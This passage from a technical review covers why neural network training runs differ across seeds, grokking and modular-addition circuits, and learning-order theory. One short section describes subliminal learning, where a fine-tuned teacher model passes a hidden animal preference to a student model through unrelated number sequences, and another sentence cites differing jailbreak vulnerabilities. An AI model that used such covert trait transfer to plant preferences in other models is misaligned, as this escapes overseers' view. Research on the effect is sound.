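Researchers could test these explanations by restarting seed 4 several times from checkpoints before and after it left the usual sequence of states, each time with a new data order. This would require the optimizer's saved state as well as the weights. If nearly all the continuations from a checkpoint failed, the run was already likely to fail at that point. If they failed about as often as continuations of a stable run, the original failure was probably bad luck. Repeating the run with 32-bit arithmetic would also help identify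 the cause. If the spikes disappeared and the stable seeds scored the same as before, this would suggest a separate numerical failure.

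## Whether initialization, data order or hardware causes the differences

Restarting a failed run with a new data order, or repeating it in more precise arithmetic, changes only one source of randomness. Researchers have used the same approach to find out what causes ordinary differences between runs. Small image classifiers differed by about the same amount after training whether the initialization, the data order or only the hardware's rounding varied. There is less evidence on language models, and some of it comes from runs whose published description appears to be wrong.

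### Changing one source at a time

To isolate a source, a researcher gives each source its own seed, then varies one seed and fixes the rest. Rounding in the hardware has no seed, so the researcher runs the software in a slower deterministic mode while studying anything else. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, did this with a 14-layer image classifier. They trained it on CIFAR-10 for 500 epochs (passes through the data), and it reached about 90% accuracy. They trained 100 networks for each row of this table:

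| What varied | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Images on which two networks disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Initialization | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Random cropping and flipping of images | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Low-level GPU library | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All of these | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One weight, by one bit | 0.21 | 10.6% |

Other combinations of sources also gave values between 0.21 and 0.26. A small recurrent language model behaved the same way. Its perplexity averaged about 75, with a standard deviation of 0.20 when only the initialization varied and 0.19 when only one bit changed.

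For the one-bit rows, Summers and Dinneen changed nothing except one random weight, which they moved to the next number that the computer can represent, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. In one pair of image classifiers, accuracy differed by 0.18 points after the first epoch, 2.33 after the second and 10.42 after the third, but by only 0.12 at the end of training. Even networks that share a seed can therefore differ far more partway through training than at the end.

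The disagreement between networks is more informative than the spread in accuracy, which may mostly reflect the finite test set. Jordan found that the mistakes of such classifiers behave almost like independent coin flips. If two networks disagree on a share $d$ of $n$ test images, and mistakes on different images are unrelated, the standard deviation of accuracy is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.106}{20{,}000}} \approx 0.0023$$

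or 0.23 points, which is about what Summers and Dinneen measured. The sources thus produce similar spreads in accuracy because they make networks disagree on similar numbers of images. The small gaps between the rows are no reason to rank one source above another.

### Why one bit is enough

Suppose that two copies of a network differ by a small vector $\delta_k$ at step $k$ and then train on the same batch. Their gradients differ slightly because the copies are at slightly different points. With plain gradient descent, the difference after the step is approximately

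$$\delta_{k+1} \approx (I - \eta_k H_k)\,\delta_k$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, $\eta_k$ the learning rate and $H_k$ the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes its curvature. The difference shrinks where the loss curves gently upwards. It grows where the loss curves downwards, as at the top of a hill, or so sharply upwards that each step overshoots, as in some loss spikes.

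Like a one-bit change, any other source of variation introduces a small initial difference between copies of a network. A new data order gives the copies different gradients at the first step, and different rounding changes the last digit of some number. Training then amplifies all these differences in the same way. Summers and Dinneen conclude that any source that changes the weights at all will produce at least as much variability as training's instability does.

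The size of the first difference mainly affects how soon the networks separate. If a difference doubled every 10 steps, a change of $5 \times 10^{-10}$ would grow to 0.05, a plausible size for a fresh random weight, in about 270 steps. With the batch size that Summers and Dinneen used, this is less than three epochs out of 500. A new initialization starts with differences of about 0.05, but the effect of starting further apart is negligible by the end of training.

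Linear models, which have no hidden layers, are an exception. Their loss has no separate valleys, so small differences do not grow. When Summers and Dinneen changed one bit in such models, no test predictions changed. The sources of randomness also had unequal effects. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.03 points when only the initialization varied and 0.10 when all sources varied.

One hidden layer was enough to bring the instability back, but a one-bit change did not always cause as much disagreement as a new initialization. In a network with one convolutional layer, two copies that differed by one bit ended up disagreeing on 6.4% of images, compared with 12.5% for two new initializations. On handwritten digits, an easier task, the figures for a slightly deeper network were 0.30% and 0.54%.

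### Loss barriers at the start of training

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, measured how this sensitivity changes during training. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train a network up to step $t$.
2. Copy it and add a small perturbation to the copy's weights.
3. Train both networks to the end on identical batches, with deterministic arithmetic.
4. Compare the finished networks.

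Their main measure is the loss barrier. They mix the weights of the finished networks $\theta$ and $\theta'$ in different proportions and find where the mixture's training loss most exceeds the same mixture of the two losses:

$$\max_{0<\alpha<1}\Big[L\big(\alpha\theta + (1-\alpha)\theta'\big) - \alpha L(\theta) - (1-\alpha)L(\theta')\Big]$$

Suppose both networks have a loss of 0.13, and the network halfway between them assigns equal probability to all ten classes, which gives a loss of $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$. If that is the highest loss on the line between them, the barrier is 2.17. A barrier of zero suggests that the two networks lie in one connected region of good solutions.

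Kwok and colleagues trained a 20-layer classifier on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps. At initialization, a perturbation only 0.01% as large as the initial weights led to a high barrier, and so did perturbing a single weight. That disturbance was well below the noise from ordinary hardware nondeterminism, so rounding alone should be able to send two runs with identical seeds into different regions.

The sensitivity fell quickly. The same small perturbations produced much lower barriers when applied at step 125, after 0.5% of training. By the halfway point, only perturbations about 10% as large as the initial weights produced any barrier. The distance between the two networks did not grow exponentially over training, so the steady doubling in the example above is a simplification.

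A shallower, wider network with a similar number of parameters was the most stable of those tested, and a warm-up ten times as long also improved stability. Combining the two lowered the barriers further but did not eliminate them for perturbations at initialization.

The effect of batch size is unclear because Kwok and colleagues contradict themselves. They say in the main text that larger batches made training more stable, but in an appendix they say that larger batches raised the barriers. They are equally inconsistent about weight decay. The runs with larger batches also lasted only 10,000 steps, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

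A barrier could come from the arbitrary order of neurons, since mixing the weights of two networks whose neurons are ordered differently combines unrelated neurons. Kwok and colleagues tested this by using an algorithm to reorder one network's neurons to match the other's, but the barriers did not fall.

The algorithm may have missed a better ordering. But similar methods lower barriers between networks with different initializations, so Kwok and colleagues think it more likely that their networks had learned different functions. The networks' internal representations differed more when the barrier was higher, which supports this explanation.

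### Randomness that starts later

Summers and Dinneen seem to disagree with this account of early sensitivity. They trained networks identically for a set number of epochs, then let one source of randomness vary. When the randomness began after 50 of the 500 epochs, accuracy varied nearly as much as when it was present from the start. The spread shrank only gradually as the randomness began later.

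Kwok and colleagues perturb the weights once, then train both networks on the same batches. Summers and Dinneen let the randomness continue, so networks that separate at epoch 50 go through about 44,000 more steps with different batches or rounding. Kwok and colleagues confirmed that continuing noise produces barriers at least as high as a single perturbation of comparable size does.

The measures also differ. Networks with no barrier between them can still classify individual images differently, and Kwok and colleagues found that their representations are not identical. The spread in accuracy shrinks slowly as networks become more similar, because it depends on the square root of the disagreement. If networks disagreed on a fifth fewer images, the spread would fall by only about a tenth.

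Both results could be right if the first few hundred steps largely determine which region a network ends up in, while later randomness affects which borderline images it gets wrong. This explanation is a guess, because neither study measured both barriers and accuracy for the same late-starting randomness, and they used different learning rates.

### Mislabelled runs in the PolyPythias

Fewer experiments on transformers separate these sources of variation. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports that, in small models that learned an artificial task, initialization and data order had similar effects on accuracy for unfamiliar kinds of input, and neither affected accuracy on familiar kinds. This agrees with the results for image classifiers, although the comparison used only three seeds per source.

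The PolyPythias seemed to offer the same comparison for ordinary pretraining, through the six extra 160-million-parameter runs that van der Wal and colleagues describe as changing only the data seed or only the weight seed. Nishida and colleagues used these runs in their study of data influence, which also found that some transitions come later in smaller models. They measured how far a batch moves the weights towards their final values $\theta^*$:

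$$\lVert \theta^* - \theta_t \rVert^2 - \lVert \theta^* - \theta_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

Nishida and colleagues estimated how much individual texts helped and tracked which subjects, such as science or literature, were most common among the texts that helped most and least. In the three runs with different initial weights, the mix of subjects changed in nearly the same way and at similar times. The runs with different data orders followed the same broad pattern with somewhat more variation, mostly because of one run. The researchers tentatively concluded that data order may matter more than initialization.

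However, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) report in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that the released weight-seed runs have the same initialization and data order as the standard run. They are in effect reruns that drifted from the original, presumably because of small numerical differences. By step 143,000, their weights were about as far from the original's as those of the data-seed runs were.

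The data-influence study therefore cannot show how a new initialization affects training. It suggests that runs with the same initialization and data order can go through similar changes but end with very different weights. Its comparison of data orders is also uncertain, because Nishida and colleagues sampled texts from what each run was training on at the time. Runs with the same data order were training on the same texts, which alone could make their results more alike.

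A shared seed also guarantees little similarity between larger models. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* that 1-billion-parameter models retrained from the same seed were only slightly closer to the original in refusal behaviour than models trained from a new seed.

Language models may not become steadily less sensitive to perturbations as training continues. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned the MultiBERTs from three pretraining checkpoints and perturbed them during fine-tuning. They found that the barriers on two of the five tasks were highest for the final checkpoint, after 2 million steps, and that longer pretraining had a similar effect in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model. These experiments perturb fine-tuning, so they do not show how sensitive pretraining is at those checkpoints.

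### A lasting trace of initialization

Initialization can have a detectable effect even when the finished models differ considerably. Tang and colleagues studied subliminal learning, in which one model passes a preference to another through apparently unrelated data. They fine-tuned a "teacher" model to favour a certain animal, had it write number sequences, and trained a "student" model on them. They then measured how much more probable the animal's name became. For comparison, they trained control students on numbers from a model without the preference.

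For this experiment, they added two models that really do share data order but not initialization. The table gives the results for Pythia models with 160 million parameters:

| What teacher and student share | Students that exceeded every control | Median increase in probability among them |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same pretrained model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initialization only | 47% | 6.0 points |
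| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

By this measure, initialization matters much more than data order. One possible reason is that models with the same starting weights keep their neurons in roughly the same order, so an update that works for one also works for the other. This would be consistent with the barriers that Kwok and colleagues measured, which reordering the neurons did not lower.

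The result may not hold for other models. Among 1-billion-parameter OLMo models, transfer was as common between models that shared only their initialization as between those that shared neither initialization nor training text (37% in both cases). It was more common between models that shared only the text (48%). Tang and colleagues designed the experiment to test whether transfer can happen at all, and used many different training settings, so the percentages are only a rough guide to its strength.

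### Whether the question has an answer

Asking which source matters most assumes that each one contributes its own part of the final variation. The CIFAR-10 results contradict this. If initialization, data order, image changes and GPU rounding made independent contributions, their variances would add up, and the standard deviation with everything varying would be

$$\sqrt{0.23^2 + 0.25^2 + 0.23^2 + 0.22^2} \approx 0.47$$

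points. The measured value was 0.26. Each source alone produced between 72% and 92% of the total variance, so the "shares" add up to about 320%.

A game in which a player tosses two fair coins and wins if they match has the same property. Turning over either coin always changes the result, but knowing how one coin landed doesn't help predict whether the player won, so it makes no sense to ask which coin contributes more to winning.

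Two different quantities correspond to these two facts about the coins. Let $Y$ be the outcome, $S_i$ one source and $S_{-i}$ all the others:

$$A_i = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid S_{-i})\big], \qquad M_i = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid S_i]\big)$$

$A_i$ measures how much the outcome varies when only source $i$ changes. $M_i$ measures how much the average outcome depends on source $i$ when the others vary freely. The two are equal if the sources are independent and their effects add. But if two fair coins are flipped and the outcome is 1 when they match and 0 when they don't, $A_i$ is 0.25 for each coin and $M_i$ is zero. Summers and Dinneen estimated $A_i$ for one setting of the other sources. A large value for initialization does not mean that some initializations are better than others on average.

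In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small transformers on artificial statements about the positions of cities, then fine-tuned them on a new geometric task. The models' final pretraining losses were within 5% of one another, but their accuracy on new combinations of cities ranged from 7% to 50%.

Yang and Park then combined the initializations of ten runs with the data orders of the same ten. A run's original score did not predict how well its initialization would do with other data orders, or how well its data order would do with other initializations. They conclude that a good result depends on the combination. But they trained each combination only once. If tiny numerical differences can change the outcome, repeating a good combination might give a poor result, and the combination would not explain the good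 result either.

The question of which source matters is therefore not well posed for the final performance of most networks. The sources can still be ranked by how large a difference they cause early in training, which affects how long two runs stay alike. A new initialization changes nearly every weight before training starts, a new data order changes them at the first step, and rounding differences initially change only their last digits. Runs with the same seed could therefore share the exact timing of their earliest stages and still end up as far apart as runs with different seeds. The early checkpoints of the mislabelled PolyPythias could show how long such agreement lasts in a language model.

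The question also makes sense for specific traces in the finished model, such as the one Tang and colleagues found. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) similarly argues that the effect of initialization on performance depends on how much of the initialization survives training.

Deliberately replacing one kind of initialization or data order with another is different from changing the random seed. For example, Elgaar and Amiri found that shuffled text gave noisier gradients than sorted text in their smaller Pythia models, but that the difference was smaller in larger models. An effect like this can be real and repeatable even if no particular shuffle is better than any other.

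## Which algorithm a small network learns, and when

Comparing scores, answers or weights shows whether two networks ended up alike, but not how either one reaches its answers. Some small networks solve arithmetic problems in such a regular way that researchers can read the algorithm from the weights and check whether different seeds learn the same one. Many of these networks also grok, meaning they suddenly generalize long after fitting the training data, so researchers can measure how much the seed affects when this happens.

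### Adding numbers on a circle

Modular addition works like a clock, on which three hours after 10 is 1. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. The networks trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. They first memorised these pairs and later learned a general method with three steps:

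1. The network represents each number $a$ by $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. This places the numbers on a circle. It does so for a few different frequencies $k$.
2. It adds the angles of $a$ and $b$ by multiplying these values. The cosine of the combined angle is the product of the two cosines minus the product of the two sines, and a similar rule gives the sine.
3. It gives every possible answer $c$ a score, with a weight $\alpha_k$ for each frequency:

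$$\mathrm{score}(c) = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is correct. One frequency alone would separate the answers poorly, because some wrong answer would always score 0.998. The main network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have a weight of 1, the correct answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6, because the cosines all peak only at the correct answer.

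This formula explained 95% of the variance in the main network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the scores, the network could no longer do the task. When they removed everything else, its loss fell by 70%.

### The same method with different frequencies

Nanda and colleagues found this method in all five seeds, but each seed used different frequencies:

| Run | Frequencies |
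|---|---|
| Main run | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

Only the frequencies 31, 42 and 52 occur twice. Random selection in every run would produce about 2.8 such repeats on average, so these five runs provide no evidence that networks prefer particular frequencies.

The task itself favours no frequency over any other. Relabelling the numbers by multiplying them all by the same nonzero constant modulo 113 keeps every sum correct but turns one frequency into another. Because 113 is prime, some constant will turn any frequency into any other. Only the initialization or the choice of training pairs can therefore lead a network to learn some frequencies rather than others. There are 56 distinct frequencies, which gives 3,819,816 possible sets of five, or 68,211 if sets that differ only by relabelling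 count as the same.

Almost any small set will do. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, considered $m$ random frequencies with equal weights, for addition modulo $n$. They proved that the correct answer beats every other by more than $\delta m$, with probability at least $\rho$, if

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

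For $n = 113$, four frequencies are enough for the correct answer to lead by more than a tenth of its own score at least half the time.

In other settings, the seed has less effect on which frequencies a network uses. Networks with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings use all the frequencies regardless of seed. McCracken and colleagues found that networks trained on addition modulo 66, which is not prime, tended to learn frequencies that share a factor with 66.

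### Weak and strong universality

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended this work to other groups. A group is a set with an operation that, like addition, has a neutral element and an inverse for every element. One example is the set of 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where the operation is to do one rearrangement after another.

A representation of a group assigns each element $a$ a matrix $\rho(a)$ such that $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the networks embed both inputs as such matrices, multiply them, and score each answer $c$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})$. The trace is largest when $c = ab$. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, so the method of Nanda and colleagues is a special case.

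The rearrangements of five objects have six useful representations. Chughtai and colleagues trained networks with 50 random seeds to see which ones they learn. The networks most often learned a one-dimensional representation called "sign" and a four-dimensional one called "standard". They learned another four-dimensional representation and two five-dimensional ones less often, and never learned the six-dimensional one. Most runs used two representations, but some used more.

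The order of learning was only partly consistent. Networks consistently learned the sign representation early, but the others did not appear strictly in order of dimension. In the run that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, the sign representation appeared around epoch 250 and the standard representation around epoch 50,000. The sign representation only distinguishes rearrangements that take an even number of swaps from those that take an odd number, which is easy to learn but still leaves 60 possible answers.

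Chughtai and colleagues distinguish two kinds of universality. Under strong universality, all networks trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits. Under weak universality, they follow the same principles but implement them in somewhat arbitrary ways. The results from the 50 seeds support only the weak form.

Later work disputes which algorithm the networks learn. McCracken and colleagues report that *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) examined networks trained under identical conditions and found a different mechanism, based on cosets. Cosets are the equal-sized blocks into which a subgroup divides a group. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) argues that both accounts missed much of the internal structure. Its explanation fits a large fraction of the networks, but many of the others do not use the mechanism it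 describes.

This weakens the claim that all these networks share one algorithm, but probably not the finding that their representations differ across seeds. Chughtai and colleagues identified each network's representations by comparing its scores with the trace formula, and that comparison does not depend on how the network computed the scores.

### Clocks and pizzas

Networks can also add on a circle without multiplying sines and cosines. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call the method of Nanda and colleagues the clock, because it adds angles. Their alternative, the pizza, takes the midpoint of the two points on the circle:

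$$\frac{E_a + E_b}{2} = \cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre. The network only has to find the line nearest to the midpoint, which is like finding the right slice of a pizza. ReLU neurons can easily compute the absolute values this requires, whereas the clock algorithm requires multiplication, which attention can provide.

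The pizza method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 have their midpoint at the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The two methods therefore produce different scores:

$$\text{clock: } \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big) \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

Zhong and colleagues built two tests on this. Distance irrelevance is near 0 if the correct answer's score depends mainly on the difference between the inputs, as in the pizza, and near 1 if it does not. Gradient symmetry measures whether changing either input's embedding affects the scores in the same way, which is true of the pizza but not the clock. They compared a transformer whose attention was fixed at a constant value with an ordinary one:

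| | Constant attention (pizza) | Learned attention (clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Gradient symmetry | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with mixtures of constant and learned attention. Networks with more learned attention tended to use the clock algorithm, and wider networks needed more of it to do so. They also say that small changes in initialization can change the algorithm. But each run had its own randomly chosen mixture, so these experiments do not show how often changing only the seed would change the algorithm.

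The clock and pizza categories also leave out most of the networks. Only 34% of the successful one-layer networks passed a strict test for circular embeddings, and the share was 6% to 12% for networks with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or complicated curves. These figures may exaggerate the variety, because the test requires each main direction of the embedding to be a single wave. A network that mixes several frequencies in one direction would fail the test even if it used the clock or the pizza.

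### Whether these are versions of one algorithm

McCracken and colleagues argue that clock and pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem says, for example, that the remainders after division by 7 and 13 identify any whole number from 0 to 90. Each remainder leaves a set of candidates, and only one number is in both sets. If the remainders are 3 and 10, that number is 10. In the networks, neurons of one frequency respond to candidates that are close together on that frequency's circle, and combining several frequencies narrows the candidates down to one.

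The evidence for this common template is good. In the first layer of clocks, pizzas and simpler networks, almost every neuron's input was close to a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$. Replacing neurons with formulas of this form usually left accuracy unchanged. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the wave method in a very different kind of model, an image generator trained on pictures of the numbers, which also grokked and used trigonometric identities.

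Clock and pizza networks can share a template and still use different circuits because, as *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) points out, many circuits can implement one algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, arguing that the two architectures do the same thing and that the clock does not occur naturally.

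Researchers trained hundreds of networks and recorded which pair of inputs activated each neuron most strongly. With either kind of attention, the two inputs were usually close together on the neuron's circle. The distributions for the two kinds of transformer were about 0.03 apart on a distance measure where 0 means identical, and both were between 0.17 and 0.20 from the distribution for a network that received the two embeddings side by side. The first-layer neurons of a clock network published by Zhong and colleagues also formed the disc expected of a pizza network.

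But Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' appendix contains evidence against the stronger claim. The distance between the two kinds of transformer on gradient symmetry was 0.78, which they call a "very strong difference". The networks with learned attention were spread widely between the two extremes, and a few of their first-layer neurons responded partly to the sum of the inputs, as expected from a clock. This looks more like a continuum than a single algorithm.

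The networks therefore seem to follow the same general procedure but differ in some steps. With only three circles left, a clock network still answers every pair correctly, while a pizza network fails on certain pairs. A description general enough to cover both networks cannot predict this difference in accuracy.

### How much the seed affects grokking time

Nanda and colleagues divide training into three phases. In their main run, the network memorised the training pairs by epoch 1,400 and built the trigonometric circuit between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, while test loss stayed high. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay removed what the network had memorised, and test accuracy jumped. The networks trained from all five seeds went through these phases. They finished memorising at about the same time, but the later phases began and ended at different epochs.

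Different layers may also develop in a fairly consistent order. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) notes that in studies of modular addition, the output weights typically form a circle before the embeddings settle.

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, measured how the time to grok depends on training settings, using 384 combinations and a network with two hidden layers. For the 297 runs that grokked, it was roughly

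$$T \propto H^{-0.27}\,D^{-2.04}\,\eta^{-0.50}\,\lambda^{-0.64}$$

where $H$ is the network's width, $D$ the share of all pairs used for training, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\lambda$ the weight decay. Doubling $D$ makes grokking about four times as fast, while doubling the width makes it only 1.2 times as fast. The formula explains 73% of the variance in the logarithm of $T$.

The seed mattered much less. Kataria repeated ten of the settings with five seeds each, and the standard deviation of grokking time was typically 8% of the mean. Changing the amount of training data by 4% would shift grokking time by about as much. The largest standard deviation was 18% of the mean, in a setting where networks barely grokked within the 150,000 steps allowed.

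Another set of runs had a similar spread. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) trained networks on addition and multiplication together, with three seeds at each level of weight decay. These are the results for addition:

| Weight decay | Mean step at which networks grokked | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 13,333 | 2,620 (20%) |
| 0.5 | 16,267 | 685 (4%) |
| 0.3 | 28,467 | 1,586 (6%) |
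| 0.2 | 45,167 | 1,307 (3%) |
| 0.1 | 97,967 | 3,172 (3%) |
| 0 | Never | |

Three runs are too few to measure a standard deviation accurately, so the differences between the percentages may mean little. The effect of weight decay is much clearer, since networks with the strongest decay grokked about seven times as fast as those with the weakest.

### Runs that never grok

Average grokking times leave out runs that never grok, and whether a run groks can depend heavily on the seed. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) trained 12,000-parameter networks on addition modulo 10. The share that grokked was 20% without weight decay, 27% with a decay of 0.01, 90% with 0.1 and 0% with 1.0. (The paper reports ten seeds per setting, but 27% of ten is not a whole number of runs.) The outcome therefore varied by seed at every setting except 1.0, where every run failed.

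The amount of training data has a similar effect. Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked when trained on 30% to 50% of the pairs. With 60% or more they generalised immediately, and with 20% or less they had not generalised after 40,000 epochs.

There is less evidence on the scale of the initial weights. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) controlled grokking by scaling a network's weights. In image networks trained on the Ising model, a simple model of magnetism, results varied slightly more across seeds in the settings where generalisation was most delayed, and one of the ten seeds persistently failed to grok. In modular addition, all five seeds reached 100% accuracy in every setting.

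### Different routes to the same solution

Hu and colleagues repeated Nanda and colleagues' experiment with 40 seeds and found that some runs converged thousands of epochs before others. This is compatible with the small spread that Kataria found, because the gap between the fastest and slowest runs tends to grow with the number of runs. If networks grok after 10,000 epochs on average with a standard deviation of 8%, the fastest and slowest of 40 will typically be about 3,500 epochs apart.

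The runs also took different routes through the hidden states of the training map. All started in one state and ended in another, but only the fast ones went there directly. At the first change of state, the overall size of the weights fell by about 1.7 standard deviations in the fast runs and by either 0.6 or 2.1 in the slower ones. Hu and colleagues conclude that the drop in the fastest runs was "just right".

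They found a similar split in networks that had to learn which three of 40 bits were relevant. The size of the weights fell at the first transition in fast runs and rose in slow ones.

These differences appear early, but Hu and colleagues did not show that they can be used to predict when a run will grok. Their regression on finished runs explains 97.7% of the variance here, but this is partly circular because runs enter one of the states when they reach low loss, so a run that converges late spends less time in it. A real forecast would use only checkpoints from before grokking and be tested on new seeds.

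### Early signs of grokking

Kataria also found that networks whose weights shrank faster grokked sooner, but that the size of the weights after memorisation did not predict grokking time. The correlation with shrinking speed comes from only 14 runs with different training settings. Stronger weight decay shrinks the weights faster and makes grokking happen earlier, so the correlation may not help predict which of two runs that differ only in seed will grok first.

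*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) shows that such a correlation can mislead. It predicted the onset of grokking from measured timescales of memorisation and generalisation. When weight decay varied, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the observed onset, but they added no detectable information beyond the weight decay and the modulus.

Other measures detect the change as it happens. The signal proposed in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) peaked at roughly the time generalisation began, too late to forecast it.

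Nanda and colleagues found the best early sign of the jump in test performance. They measured the loss using only the network's final frequencies, and this loss began to improve while ordinary test loss was still flat. These frequencies are known only after training ends, but a companion measure avoids this problem by removing each of the 56 frequencies in turn and taking the highest resulting training loss. Both measures can show that a general circuit is forming, though Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that neither can predict when the jump will come.

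### What carries over to language models

A sudden jump in performance can follow a long period of gradual change inside the network, and this is the most useful lesson for language models. Two runs with equally bad test scores may be at very different stages of forming the same circuit, a difference that comparing only their scores would miss.

The small effect of the seed on timing may also carry over to language models, at least for simple circuits. Aoyama and colleagues found that the timing of induction heads depended far more on batch size and context length than on the seed. But the grokking times themselves do not carry over, because the small networks see the same few thousand examples repeatedly and can memorise all of them long before they generalise. A language model usually sees much of its text only once or a few times, and it learns many skills at once.

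Nanda and colleagues add that larger models solve harder tasks with more circuits, and that their own analysis took a lot of manual work. Nobody has a complete list of the algorithms a language model could use for an ordinary task, so it is much harder to tell whether two models use different algorithms or variants of the same one.

The arbitrary choice of frequencies is probably a poor guide to most of what language models learn. Every frequency works equally well for addition modulo 113, whereas some words and patterns are far more common than others in ordinary text. Networks trained from different seeds should differ most where several solutions work about equally well. The small transformers that learned competing grammatical rules fit this expectation, because the seed influenced them most when the training data only weakly favoured one rule.

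## Why theory expects a fixed order of learning, and where it does not

Mathematical theories of training help explain why networks with different seeds often learn in the same order. In the best-understood cases, the data determine the order if some patterns are clearly stronger, simpler or more common than others. If two patterns are nearly equal, small differences in the starting weights determine which one the network learns first. Most of these results concern networks far simpler than a language model.

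### Deep linear networks

The simplest useful case is a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinear function between them. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) gives exact formulas for its training. A single matrix could compute everything this network can, but the second layer changes how the network learns.

The correlations between inputs and outputs break down into separate patterns, each with a strength $s$ (a singular value of the correlation matrix). Suppose that one weight, $w_1$, carries a pattern into the hidden layer and another, $w_2$, carries it out. The product $a = w_1 w_2$ measures how much of the pattern the network has learned. Gradient descent on the squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}(s - w_1 w_2)^2$ gives

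$$\tau\frac{dw_1}{dt} = w_2(s - w_1w_2), \qquad \tau\frac{dw_2}{dt} = w_1(s - w_1w_2)$$

where $\tau$ is the inverse of the learning rate. If the two weights start out equal, they stay equal, and

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s-a)$$

Learning is slow while $a$ is tiny, then speeds up, and stops when $a$ reaches $s$. Starting from $a_0$, the network has learned half the pattern at time

$$t = \frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\frac{s-a_0}{a_0}$$

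Doubling the strength roughly halves this time, whereas the starting value matters only through its logarithm. The table compares two pairs of patterns that all start at 0.001:

| Strengths | Times to half strength | Start at which the stronger pattern loses its lead |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 1.33τ and 3.45τ | About 3 × 10⁻⁹, or 330,000 times lower |
| 1.05 and 1 | 3.31τ and 3.45τ | About 0.00074, or 26% lower |

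Different seeds could easily produce a 26% difference but are unlikely to produce a 330,000-fold one. The order is therefore robust to the choice of seed when strengths are well separated, but depends on the seed when they are nearly equal.

The formula assumes uncorrelated inputs, a very small learning rate, and patterns that start in separate directions in the hidden layer. Random initial weights don't satisfy the last condition, so patterns compete for the same neurons and learning takes longer. Saxe and colleagues ran 100 simulations from random initial weights and found the formula a reasonable approximation. It also worked for a nonlinear network on the same task, though they warn that this probably depends on the task.

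With only one layer of weights, the order disappears, and every pattern reaches half strength after about 0.69τ, however strong it is. Networks with more layers learn patterns at different times only because they build each one from a product of weights.

### What a network learns about a canary

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, applied these equations to learning about living things. A small example in the same spirit has four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the animals move and the plants have roots. Each item also has one property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. These data contain four patterns:

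| Pattern | Strength | Time to half strength |
|---|---|---|
| What all the items have in common | 2.65 | 1.49τ |
| Animals or plants | 1.73 | 2.15τ |
| Canary or salmon | 1 | 3.45τ |
| Oak or rose | 1 | 3.45τ |

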